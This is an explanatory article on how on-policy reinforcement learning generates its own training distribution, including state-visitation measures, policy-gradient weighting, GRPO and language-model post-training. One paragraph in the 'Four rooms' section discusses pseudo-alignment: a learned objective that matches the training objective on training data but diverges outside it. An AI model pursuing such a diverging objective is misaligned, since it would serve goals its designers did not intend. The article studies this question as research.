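# State-visitation distributions as the training distribution of on-policy reinforcement learning

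## How on-policy reinforcement learning produces its own training data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go and video games, to control robots and, more recently, to improve large language models after their initial training on text. In most other kinds of machine learning, somebody assembles the training examples before training starts, but in on-policy reinforcement learning the learner's own behaviour generates them, so they change as training changes that behaviour. This makes it hard to specify the training distribution, meaning which situations the system trained on and how often each came up.

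### States, actions and rollouts

The learner, or agent, interacts with its environment in steps. At each step, the agent takes an action in the current state, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a numerical rating of what just happened. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's main concepts, defines a state as a complete description of the world and an observation as a partial one. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a maze, where one camera image of a door may match many locations. In the simplest models, the agent sees the whole state.

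A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode begins in a state that the environment draws from a start-state distribution, and it ends when the agent reaches a final state or runs out of steps. The record of an episode's states, actions and rewards is called a rollout. The return is the sum of those rewards, often with later ones discounted. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the expected return as high as possible.

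The probability that policy π produces a particular rollout τ is a product:

P(τ | π) = ρ₀(s₀) × ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here ρ₀ is the start-state distribution, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and the product runs over all steps. The first two factors belong to the environment, and training does not change them. Only the third, the probability of the chosen action, depends on the network. Because the factors multiply, changing the probability of an early action also changes the probability of every trajectory that continues from it. If a policy takes a certain turn in one episode out of a hundred, and that turn is the only way into some rooms, those rooms appear in at most one rollout out of a hundred, however the policy would act inside them. Each policy π therefore has its own state-visitation distribution, written d^π, which gives the share of time it spends in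 each state.

### The training loop

*DORA* (2026), a paper on a system for training language models, divides each round of training into three stages. The current policy produces a batch of rollouts, the system scores them, and the learning algorithm uses the scores to update the policy. On-policy training does not reuse the batch, so the next round starts with new rollouts from the updated policy.

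The scores usually enter the update as advantages. The advantage of an action is how much better it turned out, or is expected to turn out, than the policy's average in that state. The update makes an action more likely in that state if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Because the advantage is measured against the policy's own average, the same action with the same reward can have a large advantage early in training and almost none later, when the policy chooses it nearly every time.

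On-policy algorithms learn less from each sample because they "don't use old data", according to OpenAI's *Algorithms*, a guide to the standard methods. They discard old data because each update has to estimate the direction in which to move the parameters to increase the current policy's expected return. That direction is an average over the current policy's rollouts. Rollouts from an older policy contain too many of the states and actions that the policy has since moved away from, so an average over them estimates a different quantity. Without special corrections, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, the old data bias the result.

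### Fixed datasets and stored rollouts

In supervised learning, the model's outputs do not affect which data it trains on next. For example, an image classifier might train on a million labelled photographs that someone has already collected. "The training distribution" then means the contents of the dataset or the source from which the collectors drew it. In reinforcement learning, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training distribution is non-stationary because it changes whenever the policy changes. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes both a harm and a benefit of this. A learner that trains on its own behaviour can get stuck in a small part of the state space, but it can also leave a bad region and stop spending effort on it.

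Off-policy reinforcement learning sits between on-policy and offline learning. Its algorithms can learn from rollouts that another policy produced, typically by keeping a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which each update draws a sample. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the buffer holds data from many policies, because the policy keeps changing while the buffer fills. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the offline setting by its static dataset, a fixed set of recorded steps from which alone the algorithm must find the best policy it can. In that setting, "training distribution" has its supervised-learning meaning again, because the dataset already exists and can be inspected directly.

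A developer can also keep a file of on-policy training data by logging every rollout before the algorithm discards it, which is sensible for later inspection. But the log would hold the output of many different policies, most of which no longer exist by the end of training. Anyone using it to describe what the final policy trained on would still have to decide how much the early rollouts should count.

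### A language model as a policy

All of this vocabulary carries over to language models. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, defines the state as the prompt together with the text generated so far, and the action as the next token, a word or piece of a word. A whole answer is then a path through states, each one token longer than the last. The start-state distribution is the distribution over prompts, and the episode ends when the model produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit, as *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. The environment has almost nothing to do except append the chosen token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) draws the consequence that, once the prompt is given, all the randomness lies in the policy. (This holds for a single answer. When a user replies or a tool returns a web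 page, the environment contributes text of its own.)

Murphy also describes the same training as a problem with a single state, the prompt, and a single action, the entire answer. The mathematics of the update can work in either form, but the two differ in whether the distribution over states changes during training. If the prompt is the only state, that distribution is fixed, and only the distribution over actions changes. In the token-by-token description, each half-finished answer is also a state in which the model has to choose, so the distribution over states changes as the model's choices change.

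*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the company DeepSeek, shows the loop at full scale. The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, on problems with checkable solutions. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and simple rules rewarded correctness and the required format. An answer's advantage was the difference between its reward and the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose, ignoring format, that 4 of the 16 answers earn 1 and the other 12 earn 0. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage.

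Each round of sampling produced 8,192 answers, which the algorithm used once each, in 16 batches of 512. The run lasted 10,400 updates, or 650 rounds and about 5.3 million answers. A different version of the policy generated the answers in each round. But the questions came from a fixed set, which the run went through 1.6 times, sampling new answers whenever a question repeated.

Those answers grew steadily longer during training, and the word "wait" became much more frequent as the model started to go back over its own steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Late in training, the model was therefore often choosing its next token after thousands of tokens of self-correcting argument, a kind of state that the initial policy would seldom have produced. DeepSeek also capped answers at 32,768 tokens until about step 8,200, when it raised the cap to 65,536,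 so states beyond the first cap were impossible earlier in training.

The batches of 512 also show that training is only loosely "on-policy" in practice. The policy being updated is identical to the one that generated the answers only for the first batch of a round. By the sixteenth batch, it has been updated fifteen times. The algorithm compensates by using the ratio of each answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and it limits how much that ratio can drive the update. According to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most large-scale training of language models still works in such rounds, with a frozen copy of the policy generating each full batch. But *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a growing use of systems that generate and learn at the same time, so a single batch can mix rollouts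 from several earlier versions of the policy. *DORA* limits how many versions old a rollout may be. If that limit is low, the data still come from policies close to the current one.

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual alternative for language models, trains on answers that somebody else wrote, which can include states the model might never reach by itself. Nie tested whether this difference matters in practice, using a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Deliberately harsh fine-tuning on school mathematics problems lowered the model's accuracy on them from 44.8% to 42.0%, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 43.6% to 36.4%. Nie then used this damaged model as a teacher. A student model wrote the beginnings of answers, the teacher continued them, and the student learned from the continuations. The student scored 46.6% on the mathematics problems and 43.0% on MMLU, better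 than its teacher on both. A short run of on-policy reinforcement learning produced scores of 47.2% and 44.2%.

Nie takes these results as support for the view that the source of the training states matters as much as the form of the feedback. The results fit that view, but they do not isolate the effect of the source. The best mathematics score, 51.2%, came from gentle fine-tuning on the fixed dataset, which also barely reduced performance on other tasks, so the intensity of training clearly matters as well. The study also used only one small model and one target task, so differences of a few points may not carry over to larger systems.

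### Four rooms and an open question

Some central terms in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, depend on how the training distribution is defined. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system pseudo-aligned if its learned objective agrees with the training objective (in reinforcement learning, generally the expected return) on past training data but not robustly on other data. It treats whether the training objective matches the designers' intent as a separate problem. In on-policy training, whether a situation belongs to the past training data depends on what the learner did and which of its successive policies one counts, whereas with a fixed dataset one can check the data directly.

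In a small example, every episode starts in a hall with three doors, leading to rooms A, B and C. The agent opens one door, enters the room and receives a reward, and then the episode ends. The building has a fourth room, D, with no door. The start is fixed and each action always has the same result, as with a language model and a single prompt, so the policy alone determines which rooms appear in the data.

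Training lasts 100,000 episodes, split into four equal phases. To keep the arithmetic simple, the policy changes only between phases, whereas a real policy would shift a little with every update. The probability of choosing B falls from phase to phase, as it would if A gave a higher reward than B. The probability of choosing C stays at one in a million.

| Phase | Episodes | Room A | Room B | Room C |
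|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–25,000 | 0.499999 | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 25,001–50,000 | 0.799999 | 0.2 | 0.000001 |
| 3 | 50,001–75,000 | 0.949999 | 0.05 | 0.000001 |
| 4 | 75,001–100,000 | 0.989999 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

Of the four rooms, Room A is in-distribution for the final policy on any reasonable account. Room B is less clear, because it received about 12,500 visits in the first phase alone and those visits helped shape the network, but the final policy goes there only once in a hundred episodes. Room C was most likely never visited, but only because the policy tended to choose other doors, whereas no choice of door could have led to Room D.

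## The state-visitation distribution and the version that enters the update

Deciding how far Room B belongs to the training distribution requires measuring how much of its time a policy spends there. Researchers compute this in several ways, and training software often uses a different one from the field's central theorem.

### Counting visits

Suppose first that every episode lasts exactly H steps. Write P(sₜ = s | π) for the probability that policy π is in state s at step t. The finite-horizon state-visitation distribution is the average of these probabilities:

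d^π(s) = (1/H) × Σₜ P(sₜ = s | π), with t running from 0 to H − 1

The average doesn't record when the visits happened, which can matter if the best action depends on how many steps remain. *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) notes that a finite-horizon version of its method would need a separate distribution for each step.

If episodes vary in length, the undiscounted form divides the expected number of visits to s in an episode by the expected number of steps in an episode:

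d^π(s) = Σₜ P(sₜ = s | π) / Σₜ P(episode still running at step t | π)

In a task that never ends, the undiscounted form is the long-run share of steps that the policy spends in s.

The discounted form gives early visits more weight. It uses the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. Ding, Zhang and Lavaei (2022), in *On the Global Optimum Convergence of Momentum-based Policy Gradient*, define it as

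d^π(s) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × P(sₜ = s | π)

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor 1 − γ in front brings the total to one. Stopping each run with probability 1 − γ after every step and recording the state in which it stopped gives the same distribution. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) describes the result as roughly the fraction of time spent in a state, but this is a loose approximation because later visits count for less. With γ = 0.99, a visit at step 500 has less than 1% of the weight of a visit at step 0.

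In the example of the hall, each episode has one step in the hall and one in a room. The policy of the last training phase opens door A with probability 0.989999. Without discounting, Room A's share is 0.989999 / 2, or about 0.495. With γ = 0.5, the second step counts half as much as the first, the weights add up to 1.5, and Room A's share is 0.5 × 0.989999 / 1.5, or about 0.330. (This follows Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, who rescale the discounted weights so that the states before the end of an episode add up to one.)

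| Form | Hall | Room A | Room B | Room C | Room D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted, or finite-horizon with H = 2 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.0000005 | 0 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.469 | 0.0047 | 0.00000047 | 0 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.330 | 0.0033 | 0.00000033 | 0 |

Discounting moves weight from the rooms to the hall but keeps the ratio of Room A's weight to Room B's at 99 to 1, because the policy reaches both rooms at the same step. Without the hall, each room's share is the probability that the policy chooses its door.

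### The policy gradient theorem

Training moves the network's parameters θ in the direction that raises the expected return J fastest, which is the gradient of J. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that

∇J = Σₛ d^π(s) × Σₐ ∇π(a | s) × Q^π(s, a)

Here Q^π(s, a) is the action value, the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The term ∇π(a | s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more probable. (In the discounted case, their d^π lacks the factor 1 − γ, which affects only the length of the gradient.)

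One might expect a further term. When the policy changes, so do the states it visits, yet the formula contains no derivative of d^π. The proof explains why. Let V^π(s) be the expected return from state s, which is the average of Q^π(s, a) over the policy's actions. By the product rule, its gradient has two parts:

∇V^π(s) = Σₐ ∇π(a | s) × Q^π(s, a) + Σₐ π(a | s) × ∇Q^π(s, a)

The first part is the effect of choosing differently in s while all later choices stay the same, and the second is the effect of choosing differently later. Rewards and transitions do not depend on θ, so ∇Q^π(s, a) is γ times the average of ∇V^π over the possible next states. Applying the same formula to those next states, then to the states after them, and so on, adds the local effect of choosing differently at each later step, multiplied by the probability of reaching that state and by one more factor of γ per step.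 When the terms for one state x are collected, the local effect at x is multiplied by the sum of γᵏ × P(sₖ = x | π) over all steps k, which is the discounted count of visits to x.

So d^π measures how often a local change in behaviour can take effect. Q^π already accounts for the change in which states come later, because an action's value includes the value of the states it leads to. Suppose Room A gives a reward of 1 and Room B gives 0.5. If the policy moves 0.01 of probability from door B to door A, the expected return rises by 0.01 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.005. This gain already includes the effect of visiting Room A more often, so a separate term for that effect would count it twice.

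This holds only for very small changes. For a change of any size from π to a new policy π′, there is an exact formula, a lemma by Kakade and Langford that Wang and colleagues restate:

J(π′) − J(π) = Σₛ μ^π′(s) × Σₐ π′(a | s) × A^π(s, a)

A^π is the advantage under the old policy, and μ^π′ is the discounted count of state visits under the new one. A learner with only the old policy's rollouts can estimate the advantages but weights the states incorrectly, and the error grows with the size of the policy change. This is a good reason to take small steps and then collect new rollouts.

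In practice, the algorithm estimates the gradient by averaging over sampled steps, so each state counts in proportion to how often the agent visits it. If the agent had a decision to make inside Room C, that decision would have a millionth of the weight of the choice of door, however much reward depended on it. The algorithm can use advantages instead of action values, because adding the same number to every action value in a state leaves the gradient unchanged.

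### The missing discount factor

The discounted policy gradient theorem gives a visit at step t weight γᵗ. Most implementations leave this factor out. They run the policy, store the steps in a buffer and sample from it uniformly, so a late step counts as much as an early one. The states in the update therefore follow the undiscounted distribution, while the action values still discount later rewards.

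Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, found that all eight policy gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library, omit the outer discount factor. Only one of the eight papers that introduced these algorithms pointed out the omission, and two made false statements about the gradient.

They also proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. An ordinary gradient always points uphill on some landscape whose height depends on the parameters. On a smooth landscape with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, the slope along θ₁ changes with θ₂ exactly as fast as the slope along θ₂ changes with θ₁. Their counterexample has two states, with one parameter each. In state 1, the first action leads to state 2 and the second ends the episode. In state 2, the first action earns a reward of 1 and the second earns nothing. Write p₁ and p₂ for the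 probabilities of the first action in the two states, and p₁′ and p₂′ for the rates at which they rise with their parameters. The update without the outer discount is then

- for θ₁: γ × p₁′ × p₂
- for θ₂: p₁ × p₂′

The first component of the update changes with θ₂ at the rate γ × p₁′ × p₂′, and the second changes with θ₁ at the rate p₁′ × p₂′. These rates are equal only if γ = 1, so for any smaller γ the update is not the gradient of any function.

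An update that is not a gradient can still lead to a reasonable policy, so Nota and Thomas built a second example in which the update leads to the worst possible policy. A single parameter sets the probability p of the first action in every state, and γ is 0, so only the immediate reward counts. Every episode passes through two states in which the choice matters. In the first, the two actions earn +1 and −1. In the second, they earn −2 and +2, but the first action also leads to a reward of +100 one step later and the second to −100, so the best policy is clearly to always take the first action.

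The first state contributes 2p(1 − p) to the update, and the second contributes −4p(1 − p). The total is −2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever 0 < p < 1. At p = 0.5, for instance, it is −0.5. Repeated updates therefore push p towards 0, even though they contain no sampling noise. The discounted return, 2p − 1, tends to −1, and the undiscounted return, 198p − 99, tends to −99. Both are the lowest possible values, whereas always taking the first action would give returns of 1 and 99.

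This problem comes from combining undiscounted state weights with discounted action values, and discounting consistently would have prevented it. With the outer factor restored, γ = 0 leaves only the first state in the update, and its contribution is positive. With γ = 1 throughout, the two actions in the second state are worth 98 and −98, and that state contributes 196p(1 − p), which is also positive.

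A revised version of the paper, published in October 2026, corrects some mathematical statements but keeps the main result and both counterexamples. It limits the result to the expected update, summed over an episode, under the current policy. The result does not automatically carry over to algorithms that add an entropy term, rescale the gradient or reuse old data. It is also consistent with PPO, a widely used algorithm, following the gradient of a substitute objective while it works on one fixed batch. Nota and Thomas acknowledge that methods without the outer factor work well in practice, for reasons that are still unclear.

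Wang and colleagues give some of those reasons. They show that the uncorrected updates still reach the best possible return if the policy is tabular, meaning that it has a separate parameter for every action in every state. This result does not cover the example with −1 and −99, because its states share a parameter. States share parameters whenever a neural network computes the probabilities or the agent cannot tell two states apart. The proof also assumes that an episode can start in any state, which is not true in the example of the hall and its rooms.

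For other policies, Wang and colleagues bound the distance between the discounted and undiscounted distributions, measured as the sum of the absolute differences over all states. If the chance that an episode is still running after m steps is never more than α, the distance is at most

2m × (1 − γ) / (1 − α)

The error in the direction of the update also shrinks at least as fast as 1 − γ. How much this guarantees depends on the length of the episodes. If they all end within 100 steps and γ is 0.999, the bound on the distance between the two distributions is about 0.2. If they can last 1,000 steps and γ is 0.99, the bound is about 20, which is uninformative because two distributions can never be more than 2 apart by this measure. This is consistent with Nota and Thomas's remark that long tasks allow similar counterexamples even with γ at 0.99 or higher.

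Wang and colleagues also trained small neural networks on three standard control tasks, with ten random seeds each. At the lower values of γ, networks trained without the outer factor sometimes learned faster than those trained with it, although in one task the networks trained with it made faster early progress in some settings. Restoring the factor gives late steps almost no weight, which wastes much of the data. For neural networks with long episodes, then, the argument for leaving the factor out is mostly that doing so tends to work in practice.

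This problem mostly doesn't arise with language models, because the usual method gives every token of an answer the same advantage, which amounts to γ = 1. But a common version of the objective, written out in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), reweights the states in another way by dividing each answer's total by its length. If one answer has 100 tokens and another has 10,000, 99% of the visited states belong to the long answer. The division gives both answers equal weight, so a state in the long answer counts a hundredth as much as a state in the short one.

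### Visits that carry no reward signal

A policy can also visit a state very often without learning anything from it, because each visit affects the update through its advantage, and the advantage may be zero. This is easiest to see in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For G answers to the same prompt, with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

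Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all the answers score the same, every numerator is zero and so is every advantage. As *F-GRPO* (2026) points out, this happens when all the answers are right and also when all are wrong. Some versions have no ε, which leaves zero divided by zero, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the standard practice of setting the advantage to zero in that case. Leaving out the division altogether, as *TIC-GRPO* (2025) does because it can introduce bias, makes no difference here either. It does matter for mixed groups. A single correct answer among 16 has an advantage of about 3.87 with the division and 0.94 without it.

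If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the probability that all G answers are right or all are wrong is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For groups of 16, that is about 0.00003 at p = 0.5, 0.19 at p = 0.9 and 0.85 at p = 0.99. The values at p = 0.1 and p = 0.01 match those at 0.9 and 0.99. Prompts of medium difficulty therefore provide most of the signal. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how the effective batch shrinks during training as the policy improves and more prompts get full marks on every answer.

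Suppose the agent in the hall trained this way, in groups of 16 episodes, and each room had a fixed reward. In the first phase, nearly every group would include both Room A and Room B. In the last phase, about 85% of the groups would consist entirely of visits to Room A and would contribute no reward signal. The final policy visits Room A more than any earlier policy did, but it would learn nothing from most of those visits. The training distribution can therefore look quite different depending on whether we count visits or measure their influence on the network.

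*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) applies the group calculation to intermediate states in tasks where the model calls external tools. Such a state also contributes nothing if all the continuations from it score the same.

However, the network can change even when a prompt gives no reward signal. The objective in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also penalizes moving away from a reference model, and a penalty of this kind can change the network when all advantages are zero. Updates from other prompts change it as well, since all prompts share the same parameters.

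Developers often try to avoid wasting these groups. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several remedies, including DAPO, which detects uniform groups and resamples, and GRESO, which skips prompts it predicts will be uninformative. Such filtering also changes the training distribution. The file of prompts stays fixed, but which prompts enter the update now depends on how easy or hard they are for the current policy.

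### How far "on-policy" holds in practice

The theorem assumes that the policy being updated is the one that generated the rollouts. Large-scale training of language models breaks this assumption when it reuses a batch for several updates or learns from slightly outdated rollouts. Developers accept outdated rollouts to save time. *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for the training library verl, explains that many processors stand idle if every update has to wait for the longest answer in the batch.

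A less obvious gap exists even when the parameters are identical, because most systems use one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute the updates. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that the two can assign very different probabilities to the same token, sometimes 1 in one program and 0 in the other. Computers round each result, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms, and the two programs order their calculations differently. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, trace the problem to BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. In FP16 it is about 1.00098, and they found that switching to FP16 nearly removed the mismatch.

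Most of the differences are tiny, but the probability of an answer is a product over all its tokens. If the two programs differed by 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 1,000-token answer would differ by a factor of about 2.7. Real differences partly cancel out, but *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that they can still ruin a training run by themselves. The researchers wrote a generation program whose probabilities exactly match the training program's, and made only one update per batch to rule out outdated parameters as the cause. With a standard generation program, a 30-billion-parameter model's training reward climbed to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255. With the matched program, it reached 0.753.

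That experiment used a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its subnetworks for each token. Yu and colleagues find the mismatch especially severe in such models, because a small rounding difference can change which subnetworks run.

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) argues that outdated parameters and rounding differences need different remedies. The paper separates their effects by computing each token's probability a third time, using the training program with the generating program's parameters. The effect of rounding stays roughly constant during training. The effect of outdated parameters grows because each biased update moves the trained policy further from the one that generates the data, which makes the next update more biased.

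Their main tests trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on Countdown, an arithmetic game, for 40 steps. Properly on-policy training reached 46.5% accuracy. Training with one correction, which subtracts the average bias at each token, also reached 46.5% when the generating program used low-precision numbers. When that program kept its initial parameters for all 40 steps, training with the same correction reached 12.2%. Adding importance sampling, which multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies, raised this to 32.0%. These are short runs of a small model, but they suggest that stale data are harder to correct for than rounding errors.

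Token-by-token ratios also leave the distribution over states uncorrected. As Yu and colleagues explain, these ratios correct the probability of the next token given the text so far, but not the probability of reaching that text. A full correction would also multiply by the ratio of the two policies' state-visitation distributions, which Liu and colleagues estimate directly in their work on learning from stored data. The alternative is to multiply the token ratios along the whole path, but the variance of that product grows exponentially with length, and answers can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

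Group-relative training may depend less on strictly on-policy data than its usual justification suggests. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives its basic form without assuming that the data come from any particular distribution. Such a derivation can justify learning from mismatched states, but the data still contain only the states that the generating program reached. Qi and colleagues add that developers usually deploy the model with generation software too, so users get a slightly different policy from the one that training optimized. For a language model, the π in d^π is therefore best understood as the network as the generation software runs it, with the parameters it had at the time.

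## First candidate: the states the final policy visits

The simplest option is to ignore the early rollouts and call a state in-distribution if the final policy visits it with more than some chosen probability. In the hall example, with a threshold of 5% of episodes, Room A is in-distribution because the final policy goes there about 99% of the time. Room B (1%), Room C (one in a million) and Room D (zero) are all out of distribution.

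Whether Room B is in-distribution depends on when training stops. If training had stopped after the second phase, when the policy still opened door B in 20% of episodes, Room B would have been in-distribution. The last two phases added about 1,500 visits to Room B, yet by the end of them it was no longer in-distribution.

The definition also depends on how finely one divides the world into states. Even if a language model gave every token it chose a probability of 99%, it would produce any particular 1,000-token answer only about four times in 100,000 attempts, so hardly any state late in an answer would pass a 5% threshold. The threshold has to apply to groups of states that someone chooses, such as all answers that go back to correct an earlier step.

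### Deployment and the learner's own errors

The main argument for this definition is that it describes deployment. Developers normally release the final policy and stop training it. If episodes start in the same kinds of states and the environment responds as before, the states the policy meets in use follow the final-policy distribution, so its average score on fresh rollouts predicts its average performance. This prediction can fail if users write prompts unlike the training prompts, or if the deployed agent always takes its most probable action, which reduces visits to Room B from 1% to none.

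When the conditions hold, it can matter a great deal whether errors are measured on these states or on those another policy visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compare the two for imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert. The traditional method records the expert at work and trains on the recorded states. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of those states, an episode lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The learner's total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. At each of the T steps, the learner has a risk ε of making its first mistake. That mistake can take it to states the expert never visited, where it may go wrong at every remaining step.

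If ε is instead the error rate on the learner's own states, the bound is uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof uses runs in which the learner controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. Increasing t by one gives the learner control of one more action, in a state it reached itself. This adds at most u to the total cost, and only if the learner errs there. After T increases, the learner controls the whole run, and the added costs come to at most uTε.

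With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 1, the first bound is 10 and the second is 0.1. The worst case is plausible. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program is always given the correct previous output while it learns to predict a sequence, but is given its own previous output at test time. If one mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake cancels it, their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes for the same T and ε.

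The second bound is smaller only if the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, u may be as large as T, and both bounds are 10. As *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the learner must also achieve a low error rate on its own states, which a low error rate on the expert's states does not ensure.

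In some settings, the gap between the two methods is also smaller than these bounds suggest. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that learning from recordings can also achieve linear growth in T when trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes the learner for giving the expert's action a low probability. Their result requires a deterministic expert that the learner's class of policies can represent exactly, and a policy that shares its parameters across time steps. The T² bound therefore shows what can go wrong, but it is a poor predictor of how any particular system will perform.

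### DAgger

Ross and colleagues also give an algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), that trains on the learner's own states. It first trains a policy on recordings of the expert. In each later round, the current policy acts, the expert labels every visited state with the action it would have taken, and the algorithm adds these pairs to the dataset. It then trains the next policy on the full dataset. The expert can also control some of the steps in early rounds, when the learner would otherwise spend time in states that a better policy never reaches.

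In one test, the learner steered a kart around a racetrack floating in space. When trained only on a human expert's laps, it kept falling off no matter how many laps it was given, because the laps were very similar and contained little about recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the learner trained on expert play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings never included the states where the learner got stuck.

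DAgger guarantees that after N rounds, with N roughly proportional to T, at least one policy in the sequence has an error rate of at most ε_N + O(1/T) on the states it visits. ε_N is the average error of the best single policy in hindsight, measured over the states visited in all N rounds. This version of the theorem assumes unlimited rollouts in each round and a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally do not have.

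The guarantee may not hold for the last policy, because the proof bounds the average error over the whole sequence. At least one policy must do as well as the average, but the last may do worse. DAgger therefore returns whichever policy performs best in validation. Picking a policy from the sequence at random for each run would also satisfy the guarantee. In the definition of "in-distribution", "final" should therefore refer to the policy that developers select for release, which may not be the last one trained.

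*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to language models that repair software over many steps. A student model and a stronger teacher shared control of each rollout, and the teacher's share shrank during training. The teacher supplied the target action at every step. The researchers measured how far the student's choices diverged from the teacher's in states that the student reached alone. With ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's rollouts, a 4-billion-parameter student's divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126. With DAgger it stayed near 0.10, and the student solved 27.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 22.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

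The same experiment complicates the case for using only the learner's own states. On-policy distillation, in which the student generates the whole rollout and the teacher only gives feedback, reached 23.4%. The researchers attribute this to a weak student soon getting into hopeless situations, where the teacher's feedback helps little. That method also used a different loss, so the source of the states may not account for the whole difference.

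### Learning from a frozen copy

The final-policy distribution may describe deployment well but omit data that the policy's behaviour depends on. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with pairs of agents that played Atari games. Their design follows a 1963 psychology experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one controlling the movement developed adequate vision.

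The agents used Double-DQN, in which a network estimates the value of every action and the agent usually takes the one with the highest estimate. An active agent played and learned normally. A passive agent with the same architecture trained on the same batches in the same order, but it started from different random weights and had no influence on the play. The passive agent generally performed much worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average across 57 games.

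The forked version of the experiment bears most directly on the first candidate. The researchers trained one agent, split it into two identical copies and froze one. The frozen copy kept playing, and the other trained on the resulting data. At the start of this second stage, both copies had the same policy, so the learning copy was training on its own final-policy distribution. Its performance then fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

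The hall example shows how this could happen. The frozen copy opens door C once in a million episodes, so its rollouts contain almost no information about what is behind that door. As the other copy trains, changes to shared parameters might raise its estimate for door C above its estimate for door A. The trained copy would then open door C nearly every time, and the frozen copy's data would hardly ever correct the mistake. An agent that collected its own data would open the door, observe the reward and lower the estimate. A definition based on states alone misses this problem, because the hall appears in every episode and passes any threshold, even though the data contains almost no examples of opening door C.

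Ostrovski and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The collapse also occurred when the network learned by plain regression on the returns the frozen copy had received, so it did not depend on Double-DQN training on its own estimates, which can reinforce an error. It did not depend on the data coming from a single policy either. When the researchers instead froze the store of past experience, which held data from many versions of the agent, performance fell more slowly but in much the same way. In the original version with two separately initialized agents, replacing 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data with data it had collected itself greatly reduced the gap, and replacing half removed it.

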